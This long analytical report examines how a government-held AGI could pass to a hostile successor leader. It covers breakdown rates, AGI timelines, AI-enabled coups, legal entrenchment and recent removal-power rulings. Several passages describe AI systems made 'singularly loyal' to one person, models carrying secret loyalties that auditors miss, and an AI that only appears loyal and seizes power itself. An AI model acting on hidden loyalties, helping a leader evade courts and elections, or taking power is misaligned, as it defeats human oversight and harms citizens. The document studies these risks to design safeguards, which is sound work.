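The list can also overstate the number of hostile leaders. The United Kingdom is on it largely because its scores for free expression and the media have fallen, which is very different from a prime minister trying to keep power unlawfully. The United States in 2025 is a stronger case, but a V-Dem score describes a country's institutions and can't establish what a president would do with an AGI.

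For the United States, 2% to 20% seems a reasonable working range for p, the probability that a hostile leader takes office in a given term. The data don't support a p of zero. The lower end requires attempts to be several times as common as breakdowns are in Treisman's estimate, and the upper end is close to the expert survey's figure.

### AGI forecasts and the election calendar

The risk from succession begins only when a government has an AGI to pass on. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timelines. All the update's authors now think that AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is a higher bar than AGI.

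The next US presidential inauguration is on 20 January 2029. The Constitution bars Trump from being elected a third time, so power must lawfully pass to someone else by noon that day. If the forecasts are right and the government soon takes custody, the first handover of an AGI could come less than two years after it arrives. Officials would have to design safeguards, pass them into law and test them in that time, under a president who may have little interest in binding a successor.

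A modest delay in AGI's arrival would change which president inherits it. If it arrives in the spring of 2029, the next president would be the first to hold it, and the first scheduled handover might not come until 2033 or 2037. The forecasts are uncertain enough that AGI could arrive before or after the 2029 inauguration. Before the update, even the author who expected such AI soonest put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50%. The forecasts also cover only what AI can do, not whether the US government will own it, commandeer it or leave it with the companies.

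### Why the number of handovers matters

If the US government acquired an AGI at the end of 2027 and kept it for 20 years, five presidential inaugurations would take place in that time. The table applies the published rates to that period, again assuming constant and independent risks.

| Basis for the rate | Event | Per year | One term | Five terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treisman, V-Dem measure | Democracy ends | 0.07% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
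| Treisman, Freedom House measure | Country no longer "free" | 0.6% | 2.4% | 11% |
| Rau and Stokes's count, averaged over all democracies | A leader erodes democracy | 1.1% | 4% | 20% |
| Protect Democracy's survey | Democracy ends | 5% | 19% | 66% |

When the risk of a hostile leader at each handover is small, doubling the number of handovers has almost the same effect as doubling that risk. Ten handovers with a 2% risk each give an 18% chance of at least one hostile leader, and so do five handovers with a 4% risk each. Keeping an AGI in government hands for 40 years instead of 20 therefore roughly cancels the benefit of halving the chance that each new leader is hostile.

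Countries can change leaders at different rates over the same period, however. Britain changed prime minister five times between July 2016 and July 2024, while the United States changed president twice. If the danger lies mainly in who comes to power, Britain had more chances of getting a hostile leader in those eight years, but frequent turnover is a protection if leaders mainly become hostile after a long time in office. Because presidents can be re-elected, five American terms might involve only three presidents.

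### Succession in China

Rates of democratic breakdown don't measure the risk in a state that is not a democracy, such as China. China removed the two-term limit on its presidency in 2018, and Xi Jinping began a third term as Communist Party leader in 2022. Xi is 73 and has no settled successor. Since the law places few limits on the party's leader, a hostile successor would be someone who used AGI to escape the party's rules or to win the leadership by force.

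China may have only two or three changes of leader while the United States has five inaugurations, but each could be much more dangerous. After Mao Zedong died in September 1976, his chosen successor, Hua Guofeng, had four of Mao's closest allies arrested within a month, and Deng Xiaoping displaced Hua within a few years. In a similar struggle over an AGI, each faction would have a reason to secure the data centres and the people who run them before its rivals did. Xi Jinping could name a successor or take a fourth term at the next party congress, due in 2027.

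## Why inherited AGI could stop later changes of leader

A leader who loses an election and wants to stay needs help from people who can refuse. After the 2020 US election, Donald Trump asked Georgia's secretary of state to find enough votes to reverse the result there, considered appointing an acting attorney general who would back the effort, and pressed Vice-President Mike Pence to set aside electoral votes. The secretary of state and Pence refused, senior Justice Department officials threatened to resign, and Trump left office on schedule. In South Korea, the special forces commander later testified that President Yoon had ordered him to drag legislators out of their chamber during martial law in December 2024, and that he had not carried out the order.

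In a coup, soldiers' choices depend heavily on what they expect other soldiers to do. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, explains this in a 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, using Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Nobody in an army wants to fight fellow soldiers, so each tries to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. In a mature democracy, this protects the government, because each soldier expects the others to stay loyal to the constitution.

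Civilians have leverage too. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic government because discontent was so widespread. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that elites have always depended on the rest of the population for production and military power, and that this dependence supports democratic institutions. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, democracies prevent coups through legitimacy, professional norms and the number of people who can block a decision. All of these checks depend on a would-be ruler needing many people to cooperate.

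### AI that obeys one person

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this need. A leader could replace soldiers, officials and other workers with AI systems that are "singularly loyal", meaning they obey one person or a small group. The leader would then have no staff who might resign, leak or delay an order. The report also proposes safeguards, such as training AI to obey the law.

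The argument assumes AI that outperforms top experts in fields such as strategy and hacking, can do physical work through robots, and is already widely used in government and the armed forces. These requirements go beyond AGI, which need not do physical work. An inherited AGI could therefore replace much of a ministry's office staff well before it could replace the infantry.

Loyal AI can come about without anyone planning a coup. In one of the report's scenarios, an army hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a crisis. Their developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but don't specify which takes priority, so the robots obey illegal orders in some situations. Davidson told AXRP that it might even be lawful to build robots that simply obey the president as commander-in-chief. He thinks such robots would go against the design of the US Constitution, but its text makes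 no provision for a robot army.

Davidson also thinks a leader might need only about 10% of military AI systems to be loyal, as long as the other 90% do nothing in a constitutional crisis. The figure is an illustration, not an estimate. Training military AI to stay out of constitutional disputes and leave them to human soldiers therefore works as a precaution only while the soldiers are strong enough to settle those disputes. Once they aren't, the loyal systems can decide the outcome because the neutral ones won't oppose them.

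### From the first day to the next election

Suppose a hostile president inherits a government AGI in January 2029 and faces an election in November 2032. The president could first have engineers retrain the system to put presidential orders above agency rules, and restrict the strongest version to a small group on security grounds. The AGI could then privately advise the president on which legal limits have loopholes and which officials can be lawfully dismissed.

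Next, the president could use the AGI to replace officials who resist. Governments lack the staff to fully use many of their legal powers, just as Patel described for surveillance. Forethought warns that cheap AI labour would let a leader use those powers selectively, for instance by enforcing minor rules against opponents but not allies. It is especially worried about automating bodies that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. If the armed forces also had autonomous weapons that obeyed the president, protesters and courts would have much less power to resist.

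Cancelling the election would be difficult. States and counties run American elections, no law lets the president call one off, and the Constitution ends the president's term on 20 January even if no vote has taken place. In a Forethought scenario, a head of state launches a cyberattack on the country's own infrastructure, blames a foreign power, invokes emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature. An American president who tried this would still need someone to enforce their orders after their term expired, so loyal forces matter most at this point.

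A president could instead hold the election and make it meaningless. One way is to shape the result with an AI campaign adviser that opponents can't match and by prosecuting opponents to keep them busy. *Extreme power concentration* cites a UK government study that found AI models more persuasive than expert canvassers in ordinary chats. Winning a national election is much harder than persuading someone in a chat, though, because voters also hear from the other side and many have settled loyalties.

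The other way is to move the important decisions away from elected officials. Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, a scenario in which voters get rich and elect whoever offers the best material benefits, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Qureshi, who interviewed her, writes that the main political question may become whether elections matter at all. A new president could then take office on schedule while the same people kept custody of the AGI.

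AI 2027, a fictional forecast that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes an election under these conditions. In the version where humans keep control, the 2028 election goes ahead. A committee of the president, other officials and technology executives controls the most advanced AI. It gives both major parties equal access to the AI's campaign advice, partly out of principle and partly because members fear being caught favouring one side. The vice-president trails badly in March, gains a five-point lead after a treaty with China, and wins easily.

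The threat of exposure works in the story because Congress, the courts and the public can still react, and because every committee member can read the logs of everyone else's conversations with the AI. But the result doesn't settle who controls the AI. The opposition candidate, who wants Congress to take charge of it, loses, so the committee never has to hand its power to an opponent. According to the story, the committee must eventually give up its power or use the AI to subvert democracy, and both outcomes are plausible. The story helps show who might control the AI, but it can't show how likely any of this is.

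### Inheriting a system and building one

Forethought's story of an executive coup starts with a head of state bringing all frontier AI development under one new agency. A successor who inherits a finished system can skip that stage. Harry Truman became president on 12 April 1945 knowing almost nothing about the atomic bomb, and the first test came three months later. A president who had started the project himself would have needed about three years, which is most of a term.

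An heir also inherits an AGI that has already been paid for. Forethought cites estimates that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by early 2027 and that data centres could cost hundreds of billions. A president without an AGI would have to ask Congress for such sums and explain what they were for, while an heir has to fund only the running costs, which may already be in the budget.

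An inherited AGI also makes secrecy easier. A leader who builds a private army attracts attention, because the work normally takes years and involves many people. An inherited AGI is already an ordinary part of government, with its data centres, contracts and cleared staff in place. The suspicious act would be changing whom it obeys, which could take a few lines in a classified specification and some retraining. Fewer people would need to know about that than about a new project, though the engineers who did the retraining would.

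A leader who inherits AGI can move faster than one who builds it, but has less reason to trust the system. A founder chooses the staff and writes the first instructions, while an heir gets employees who joined under someone else and a model that may behave in unexpected ways. Forethought warns that developers could give AI systems secret loyalties that auditors struggle to find. A hostile president might take over a system that secretly favoured a predecessor or a company executive, and would have trouble checking.

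The table lists the main tasks for a hostile US president and the people who could still get in the way.

| Task | Has the predecessor already done it? | Who can still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Build and pay for the AGI | Yes | Congress, when funding needs renewal |
| Make it obey the president personally | Usually not | Engineers, and officials who control access |
| Run agencies with it | Only where it is already in use | Civil servants and judges |
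| Use force at home | Only if autonomous forces exist | Soldiers, police and maintenance crews |
| Control the election | No | State and county officials, and Congress |

A president who inherits only a model in a data centre still has most of this work to do, but much less remains if the model already runs the tax office, the police databases and a fleet of armed drones. How the last government used its AGI may therefore matter more than how capable the AGI was.

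### Whether the change would be permanent

Forethought goes further and argues that the leaders of an AI-enabled coup could stay in power indefinitely. Dictators who lose power by force usually lose it to insiders, whom a ruler could replace with loyal AI. Strikes would achieve little if machines did the work. The ruler's death might not end the regime, since AI systems could go on pursuing the ruler's goals. If the country's AI gave it a large enough military lead, no foreign government could intervene.

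*Liberty by Design* advises planning on the assumption that voters will one day elect a would-be tyrant. It warns that a country that automates its military and executive without also modernizing its checks and balances may never be free again.

The claim that a leader could stay in power indefinitely is much stronger than the claim that one could stay past the next election. Indefinite rule requires a steady supply of hardware and AI that stays loyal through every upgrade, for longer than any computer system has existed. The most advanced chips depend on firms such as TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands, so for some years foreign governments could put pressure on a ruler by cutting off supplies. If the AI only appeared loyal, Forethought expects it to eventually seize power for itself, which would remove the ruler without restoring elections. The argument gives good reason to fear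 that a hostile leader with loyal, automated armed forces could outstay a term. Its case for permanent rule is mostly conjecture, but a country that loses even one election this way has no assured way to restore elections.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The strongest historical evidence against the argument is that control of the American nuclear arsenal has repeatedly passed from one president to the next. The presidency has changed hands 14 times since the first nuclear test in July 1945, including once after an assassination and once after a resignation. Each new president gained sole authority to order a nuclear strike, and none used the arsenal to stop an election.

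How reassuring this is depends on how many of those presidents were hostile. If each handover had a 2% chance of bringing in a hostile leader, the low end of the range suggested earlier, there is a 75% chance that none of the 14 did. If none did, the record shows only that law-abiding presidents don't abuse nuclear weapons. At 20%, the high end, the chance of no hostile leader is only about 4%, so at least one hostile president probably controlled the arsenal and elections still continued.

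Nuclear weapons are nearly useless for keeping office. They did not help Trump change the 2020 election result. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and took his nuclear briefcase, but their coup collapsed within three days, after an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. Nuclear weapons cannot run a ministry, persuade voters or police a street, and a ruler who used them at home would destroy the country they wanted to rule. AGI could run ministries and persuade voters directly, and it could police streets through robots or willing officers. Carvalho also compares AI to nuclear technology because both have peaceful and military uses, but notes that AI is far more general.

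Critics reasonably reply that governments already have organizations that can do all of these things. The FBI, the NSA and the tax authorities can watch people, investigate them and make their lives miserable. These agencies have served presidents of both parties, and such agencies in established democracies have usually passed peacefully from one government to the next. The NSA's phone-records programme is a particularly close comparison because computers did much of the work. It passed from George W. Bush to Barack Obama and didn't keep either of them in office.

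This record shows that a government can have great surveillance capacity without ending elections. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because people ran all of these agencies and some of them refused improper orders. In 1972 the White House gave the head of the Internal Revenue Service a list of political enemies to investigate, and he locked it in a safe. Officials don't always behave so well, and the FBI spent years trying to discredit Martin Luther King. But a president who wanted to use the whole state against an election had to expect some refusals, and a loyal AI workforce would remove that obstacle. No country has yet handed over a security service that could operate without its staff, so there is no precedent to show what would happen.

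### How much time people would have to resist

Even a very capable AGI might take years to spread through a government. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes long delays between a successful demonstration and routine use, caused by old computer systems, shortages of skilled staff and public distrust. In one case the paper cites, a model identified fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist, but the tax department still acted late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for following up. A president trying to turn the whole government against an election would face similar problems, and each delay would give courts, journalists and opponents more time to notice.

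AI has advanced a great deal since that paper appeared, but better models don't by themselves make government departments adopt AI faster. However, that delay may end before a hostile leader takes office. If two law-abiding presidents spend eight years putting AGI into every agency, the third inherits the finished result. Slow deployment therefore protects more against the first successor than against later ones.

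Opposition parties, state governments and newspapers could also resist better if they had comparable AI, which could help them spot legal manoeuvres early and investigate a faked cyberattack. *Extreme power concentration* cautions that freely downloadable models spread only part of the advantage, because running AI at scale takes hardware that a few companies control. Rival systems would also be more useful against propaganda and legal tricks than against armed drones. Bullock and colleagues warn of the opposite danger, that private groups with powerful AI could leave a state too weak to govern.

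Davidson expected in 2025 that AI would learn political strategy later than coding or mathematics, where a computer can check answers quickly. That delay might protect a country whose government holds something just short of AGI, but it offers little protection once the government has AGI, because political planning is also cognitive work that an AGI could do.

The physical side of a takeover is harder to speed up. Carvalho points out that AI automates cognitive tasks, and that automating physical work to the same degree would need general-purpose mobile robots. AI 2027 suggests that converting a tenth of American car factories could produce about 100,000 robots a month. At that rate, it would take 13 months to match the roughly 1.3 million people on active duty in the US armed forces, even if every robot became a soldier. In the story, most of the robots go to factories and building sites,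 and the robot army is still much smaller than human armies in mid-2028.

Coups have succeeded with a few battalions because the other soldiers stood aside, so a hostile leader with a small robot force might not need to match the whole army. But while people still make up most of the armed forces, they can choose to resist, and the leader would have to convince them that resistance was hopeless.

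Governments could also lengthen the delay deliberately. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in 2026 as a recommendation, the United States and China postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Two US presidential elections, in 2032 and 2036, would fall within those ten years. The delay would do little to protect later elections if the government spent it automating its army and police with the AI it already had.

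## Laws and oversight bodies that a successor can repeal or empty

The obvious use for any delay before a hostile leader inherits an AGI is to pass laws limiting what that leader can do with it. American law offers five main kinds of safeguard: internal policies, executive orders, statutes, independent agencies and constitutional amendments. They differ mainly in how many people must agree before a president can remove them.

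### What it takes to undo a safeguard

An internal policy might require two officials to approve every retraining of the model. The head of the project could cancel that policy in an afternoon without telling anyone outside. A president can revoke an executive order by signing another, but normally has to publish the new order, so the public finds out. If an agency has turned an order into a regulation, the next administration usually has to publish a proposal, take comments and defend the change in court to repeal it, which can take a year or more.

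Repealing a law takes a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, and most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. A hostile president therefore can't repeal a law alone. But a weak law is also hard to strengthen, because the president can veto the stronger version, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Limits on an AGI are therefore much easier to pass before a hostile president takes office than afterwards.

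Until June 2026, an independent agency offered more protection than a statute alone, because Congress could entrust a rule to officials the president couldn't freely dismiss. A constitutional amendment offers even more, because adopting or repealing one normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and 38 of the 50 states, and the president has no formal role.

Repeal is often the hardest way to defeat a safeguard. A president can instead replace the people who enforce it with others who will approve anything. Government lawyers can reinterpret it, as they did to permit the NSA's phone-records programme. The president can also ignore it, which would be easier if an obedient AGI replaced staff who might object.

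| Safeguard | What repeal takes | An easier way to defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal policy | An order from the project's head | None needed |
| Executive order | The president's signature | A secret legal opinion that reinterprets it |
| Statute | Both houses and the president | A narrow reading, or no enforcement |
| Independent agency | Both houses and the president | Dismissing its members |
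| Constitutional amendment | Two-thirds of both houses and 38 states | Open defiance, if officials and soldiers go along |

### Why Congress can't lock its own laws

Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than it was to adopt, so that it binds later office-holders. Ordinary American statutes can't entrench a rule, because of an old principle that one legislature cannot bind the next. Ohio's legislature once "permanently established" the town of Canfield as the seat of Mahoning County. A later legislature moved the seat to Youngstown, and in 1879 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that it could. Similarly, if Congress passed a law in 2027 against using a government AGI on domestic political opponents, the Congress of 2029 could repeal it by the usual procedure.

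*Legislative Entrenchment*, by the law professors Posner and Vermeule (2002), argues for abandoning the principle that a legislature cannot bind its successors. Their example is a law that bans bicycles from a park and requires a two-thirds majority to repeal the ban. A later Congress could seemingly repeal the two-thirds clause by a simple majority and then repeal the ban the same way. Posner and Vermeule prevent this by making the clause also apply to itself, so that repealing either the clause or the ban takes a two-thirds majority.

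They find no deep reason to forbid such laws. Congress already shapes the choices of later legislators whenever it creates an agency or writes an expiry date into a statute. Entrenchment would also let a government make credible promises. Lenders might accept lower interest, for instance, if a future government needed a supermajority to repudiate its debts. *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (Roberts and Chemerinsky, 2003) defends the traditional rule in reply, and other defenders argue that the Constitution's original meaning forbids entrenched statutes. Courts have kept the rule.

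Even if Posner and Vermeule are right, their lock would do little against a hostile president, because it guards only against repeal. They list ways to get around the bicycle ban while leaving it on the books, such as a law ordering the park police to concentrate on litter. They answer that judges and legislators can recognize evasion here as they do in tax law. But a president could redirect the police without a new law, because presidents already have wide discretion over which laws to enforce most vigorously. Posner and Vermeule also take no position on whether courts should enforce the lock. If courts didn't, a compliant Congress could repeal the protected law despite the lock, and no court would stop the president from acting on the repeal.

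Politicians can make a decision last without formally protecting it from repeal. Levinson and Sachs (2015) call this functional entrenchment, and their examples include changing who can vote and handing decisions to administrators or international bodies. They doubt there is a good case for policing only formal entrenchment. Congress's procedural rules also slow repeal. *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013), a post on the legal blog Point of Order, notes that either house can require hearings or supermajorities before a bill advances, and that nobody thinks all such rules are unconstitutional. But each house can change its own rules, so these obstacles last only while a majority wants to keep them.

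### How long agencies survive

A law needs people to carry it out, and Congress usually gives that job to an agency. Agencies may close more often than political scientists long believed. Herbert Kaufman's 1970s study of 421 agencies found that only 27 had closed, but it left out any agency that had both opened and closed between 1923 and 1973.

David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) followed 426 US agencies created in 1946 or later until they closed or until the end of 1997. Of these, 251 closed. That is 59%, the figure given in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, though Lewis's article prints 62%. Changes of party in Congress and the White House were among the main causes. Opponents who fail to stop an agency's creation try again to get rid of it once they hold power. Lewis expected the risk to be greatest when one party had controlled both branches at the agency's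 creation and the other party now controlled both.

Closing an agency doesn't usually end its work. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining functions to a new board within the Department of Transportation. Lewis counts an agency as closed if its name, location and function have all changed, even when the staff and some of the duties carry on. That continuity is more reassuring for railway regulation than for AGI oversight, where the inspectors' independence from the president is itself a safeguard. If Congress moved them from an independent board into a department that answered to the president, their work would continue without that safeguard.

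*The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) reports that agencies Congress had insulated from the president lasted longer than other agencies. Insulation includes fixed terms, limits on how many members can belong to one party, and exemption from budget review by the president's staff. Lewis attributes the difference to presidents having less influence over these agencies, which keeps the agencies' decisions closer to what Congress wants and gives Congress less reason to close them.

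James, Petrovsky and colleagues found a similar pattern in UK executive agencies between 1989 and 2012, when ministers tended to close those that earlier ministers had created. How well an agency met its targets made no difference to its risk of closure. A minister could therefore close an effective AGI inspectorate because a predecessor had created it.

A safeguard's survival is also weak evidence that it still works. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, has existed since 1914, but in 2026 its members lost their protection against being fired by the president without cause.

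### Who can dismiss the overseers

In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed a president to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Trump alleged none of these. He told them that keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the district court, because the Supreme Court had upheld that law in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

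In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court overruled the 1935 decision on 29 June by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one person, who must be free to dismiss anyone else who exercises it. The FTC writes binding rules, punishes companies that break them and sues on behalf of the United States, and Roberts classed all of this as executive. The commission's other protections made no difference. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) notes that commissioners had staggered seven-year terms and that no more than three of the five could belong to one party.

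The ruling formally covers only the FTC. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now fire members of dozens of similar commissions without cause. The dissenting justices named several, which the law firm DLA Piper (2026) lists. They include the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and is perhaps the closest existing model for an AGI regulator, and the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from civil servants who believe they were fired unlawfully.

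The justices exempted the Federal Reserve in a separate case on the same day, and they did not rule on judges of special courts such as the Tax Court, or on lower-ranking officials who answer to a department head. Roberts also wrote that some bodies created by Congress hold no executive power, and he contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". Congress might therefore still be able to protect a body that inspected an AGI project and reported to Congress, but protecting one that could order the project to stop would be much harder.

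This weakens two of the most detailed plans for preventing one president from controlling a government's AI. Senator Sanders's bill relies on the same limits on removal that failed to protect Slaughter. If courts treat voting the government's shares as executive power, a president who took office in January 2029 could dismiss all seven commissioners that day instead of waiting until 2032. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed board is probably just as vulnerable, since directing a federal AGI project looks at least as executive as the FTC's policing of petrol sales.

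Congress could still require a quorum before a commission can act, or a supermajority vote, as the Congressional Research Service suggests. A supermajority would usually require at least one minority-party member to agree. How well these rules work depends on what happens when the board does nothing. Suppose the law forbids retraining the AGI unless five of seven board members approve. If a president fired four of them, the board couldn't approve anything, and the ban would stay in force until replacements took their seats. If the board instead had to vote to stop a retraining, the same dismissals would let the retraining go ahead.

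An empty board can leave the people it protects without a ruling. The Merit Systems Protection Board lacked a quorum from January 2017 to March 2022, and thousands of cases waited. Congress could avoid the problem by taking powers away from agencies, but Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that a president would probably veto this, so Congress might need a two-thirds majority to override the veto.

### Three safeguards after a change of president

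Barack Obama's rules for drone strikes began partly as a response to succession risk. His officials hurried to write them before the 2012 election, in case Mitt Romney won and inherited the drone programme without clear limits. Obama won and signed the rules on 22 May 2013. Outside war zones, they allowed the government to kill only people who posed a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, and only with near certainty that the strike would not hurt civilians. Senior officials in Washington reviewed proposed targets.

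Within months of Donald Trump taking office in January 2017, his administration had classed parts of Yemen and Somalia as areas of active hostilities, where the existing rules on strikes didn't apply. In October he replaced those rules, dropping the requirement of an imminent threat and giving commanders more freedom to approve individual strikes. Joe Biden suspended Trump's version on his first day in office, 20 January 2021, and signed stricter rules in October 2022. Trump loosened the limits again early in 2025. None of these changes needed a vote in Congress.

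A related measure partly survived because some of it was in statute. In 2016 Obama ordered intelligence officials to publish yearly figures on strikes and civilian deaths outside war zones, and Trump cancelled this in March 2019. But Congress had separately required the Pentagon to report on civilian deaths in its own operations. That requirement stayed in force, although it didn't cover CIA strikes.

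Executive order 14110, signed by President Biden on 30 October 2023, was the main federal safeguard for frontier AI. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, it required companies training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to tell the government their plans and share the results of tests for dangers such as help with biological weapons or the ability to copy itself. The order did not require any particular test. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to make the reports quarterly but never finalized it.

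Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, a few hours after taking office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Three days later he told agencies to find and undo any actions they had taken under it that conflicted with his policy. If Commerce had completed its regulation, the new administration would probably have needed a slower process to repeal it, though it could have declined to enforce the rule in the meantime.

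The inspectors general, who are watchdogs inside government departments, had the protection of a statute. Congress created most of the posts after the Watergate scandal. To dismiss an inspector general, a president must give Congress 30 days' notice and case-specific reasons. The Washington Times (2025) traces these rules to 2022, when Congress responded to Trump's removal of two inspectors general in 2020.

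On 24 January 2025 Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general without notice. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the resulting lawsuit, *Storch v. Hegseth*, they received a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and their agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings. Eight of them sued on 12 February. Two days later Judge Ana Reyes refused emergency relief, and by June the Senate was considering Trump's nominees for some of the posts.

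On 24 September 2025, Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025). But she refused to reinstate the inspectors, because Trump could remove them again with 30 days' notice, and losing those 30 days was not the kind of irreparable harm that justifies reinstatement. She then paused the case until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*. In late July 2026, a year and a half after the dismissals, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still showed no final judgment, and the two sides were preparing further motions.

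A hostile president who inherited an AGI could fire the project's inspectors and cancel their logins in minutes, while a court might need months just to declare the firings illegal. If the president retrained the model during those months, a later award of back pay would help only the inspectors.

These three cases show that a president can defeat an executive order with almost no difficulty, and that a statute that only requires notice and reasons may not be much stronger. The cases are well known because the safeguards failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often safeguards fail in general.

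### Why the Federal Reserve has held out

The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, has kept its legal independence under several presidents who wanted more control over it. Richard Nixon pressed its chairman, Arthur Burns, to keep monetary policy loose before the 1972 election, with some success, but the law did not change. In August 2025 Donald Trump went further and tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of the bank's governors, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. According to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), no president had fired a governor in the bank's 111-year history.

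The justices voted five to four to let Cook stay in office while she contested her dismissal, because Trump had not given her proper notice and a chance to respond. They also upheld the law that lets a president remove governors only for cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) stresses that the ruling did not settle whether Trump had sufficient cause, which lower courts still had to examine.

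In 1791 the First Congress created a national bank that the government partly owned but whose directors answered only to private stockholders. The majority based the exception partly on its view that the Federal Reserve descended from that bank and the national bank that succeeded it. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, saw "serious tension" between this view and the *Slaughter* ruling.

Fear of financial damage probably mattered too. The government's lawyers challenged removal limits at other agencies but not the limits for governors. The majority explained that leaving the question open would "sow doubt" about one of the world's most important financial institutions. Investors can react within hours to an attack on the central bank, so a president who seized it might face higher borrowing costs well before the next election.

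The wording of the law also affected how much a court order could protect officials. Judge Reyes saw little point in reinstating the inspectors general because Trump could lawfully have removed them after a month for almost any stated reason. An order keeping Cook in office was worthwhile because her term ran to 2038 and Trump could remove her only for cause.

An AGI board could copy the Federal Reserve's fixed terms and removal clause, but probably not its other protections. The board would have no founding-era predecessor to satisfy the Supreme Court, where even the Federal Reserve won by only one vote. Investors might also welcome the board's removal if they expected faster growth as a result.

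### The objection from democracy

A rule strong enough to bind a hostile successor also binds a lawful one. Gilbert (2019), in *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment*, describes the general trade-off: making law hard to change helps people plan but frustrates democratic majorities. With AGI the harm could be unusually great, because the people writing the rules in 2027 or 2028 would have little experience of the system. Voters in 2032 might elect a president who promised to shut the AGI down, share control of it with allies, or correct a safety rule that had turned out to be dangerous, and a board from an earlier administration could block all of this.

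Roberts made a similar argument in *Slaughter*. He wrote that when one elected person is in charge, voters know whom to blame "and whom to fire". Voters have no way to remove a board that no president can remove, and its members could abuse an AGI themselves.

The objection is strongest against rules that fix AI policy in detail. It is weaker against a ban on using the AGI to tamper with elections, spy on judges or keep a president in office after their term, because a lawful president would lose very little by obeying it. The Twenty-second Amendment, which limits presidents to two elected terms, is a similar compromise. It stopped voters from giving Dwight Eisenhower a third term, but it guarantees that they regularly choose someone new.

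That amendment also shows how such a rule might pass. Congress proposed it in March 1947 and exempted the sitting president, Harry Truman. The states ratified it in February 1951. A sitting president may likewise be more willing to accept limits on an AGI if they begin with the next administration. But this would leave the current president unbound, and a four-year ratification would be too slow if the first handover comes in 2029. Amendments can move faster when few people object. In 1971, the states took about three months to ratify the amendment that lowered the voting age to 18.

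Requiring a supermajority to change the rules is one way to let a lawful successor revise them. If a safety rule proved dangerous, members of both parties could agree to fix it. But a two-thirds requirement lets 34 senators block any change, even an urgent one, and under the traditional rule Congress could repeal the requirement by a simple majority. Requiring a supermajority for an oversight board's decisions wouldn't have this legal problem. A lawful president could act with some support from the other party, but after *Slaughter* a hostile president could dismiss members who refused and look for replacements who would agree.

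Staggered terms let each president appoint some members but not all at once. If a board has n seats with evenly spaced terms of T years, a president who begins with no allies on it needs about mT/n years to appoint m members. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve's board has seven members with 14-year terms, so appointing a majority of four would take about 4 × 14 / 7 = 8 years. With the five-year terms in Sanders's bill, it would take just under three years.

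Long terms therefore matter more than staggering. In the earlier example, where all seven of Sanders's commissioners leave office in 2032, a president elected in 2028 would also wait about three years for a majority. Staggering would mainly prevent a sudden change from no control to complete control. Eight years is as serious an obstacle to a lawful president who wins two elections on a promise to change course as it is to a hostile one. Vacancies can also arise early through death or resignation, and these calculations assume that the president can't fire commissioners.

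Time limits answer the democratic objection most directly, because a rule that expires can't bind voters forever. It makes more sense to put the limit on the government's authority to run an AGI than on the safeguards, because a hostile president could wait for a safeguard to expire or veto its renewal. Congress could authorize the government to run an AGI for two years at a time and require it to shut the system down at the end of each term unless both houses voted to continue. A hostile president would then need Congress's help to keep the system, while a lawful one could still ask for sensible changes.

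The US Constitution already puts an expiry date on army funding, which Congress can't approve for more than two years at a time. The surveillance law behind the NSA's phone-records programme also had an expiry date. It lapsed on 1 June 2015, nearly two years after Snowden's disclosures, and the next day Congress passed a replacement that ended the agency's bulk collection from that November. Without the deadline, opponents would have needed the votes for a repeal.

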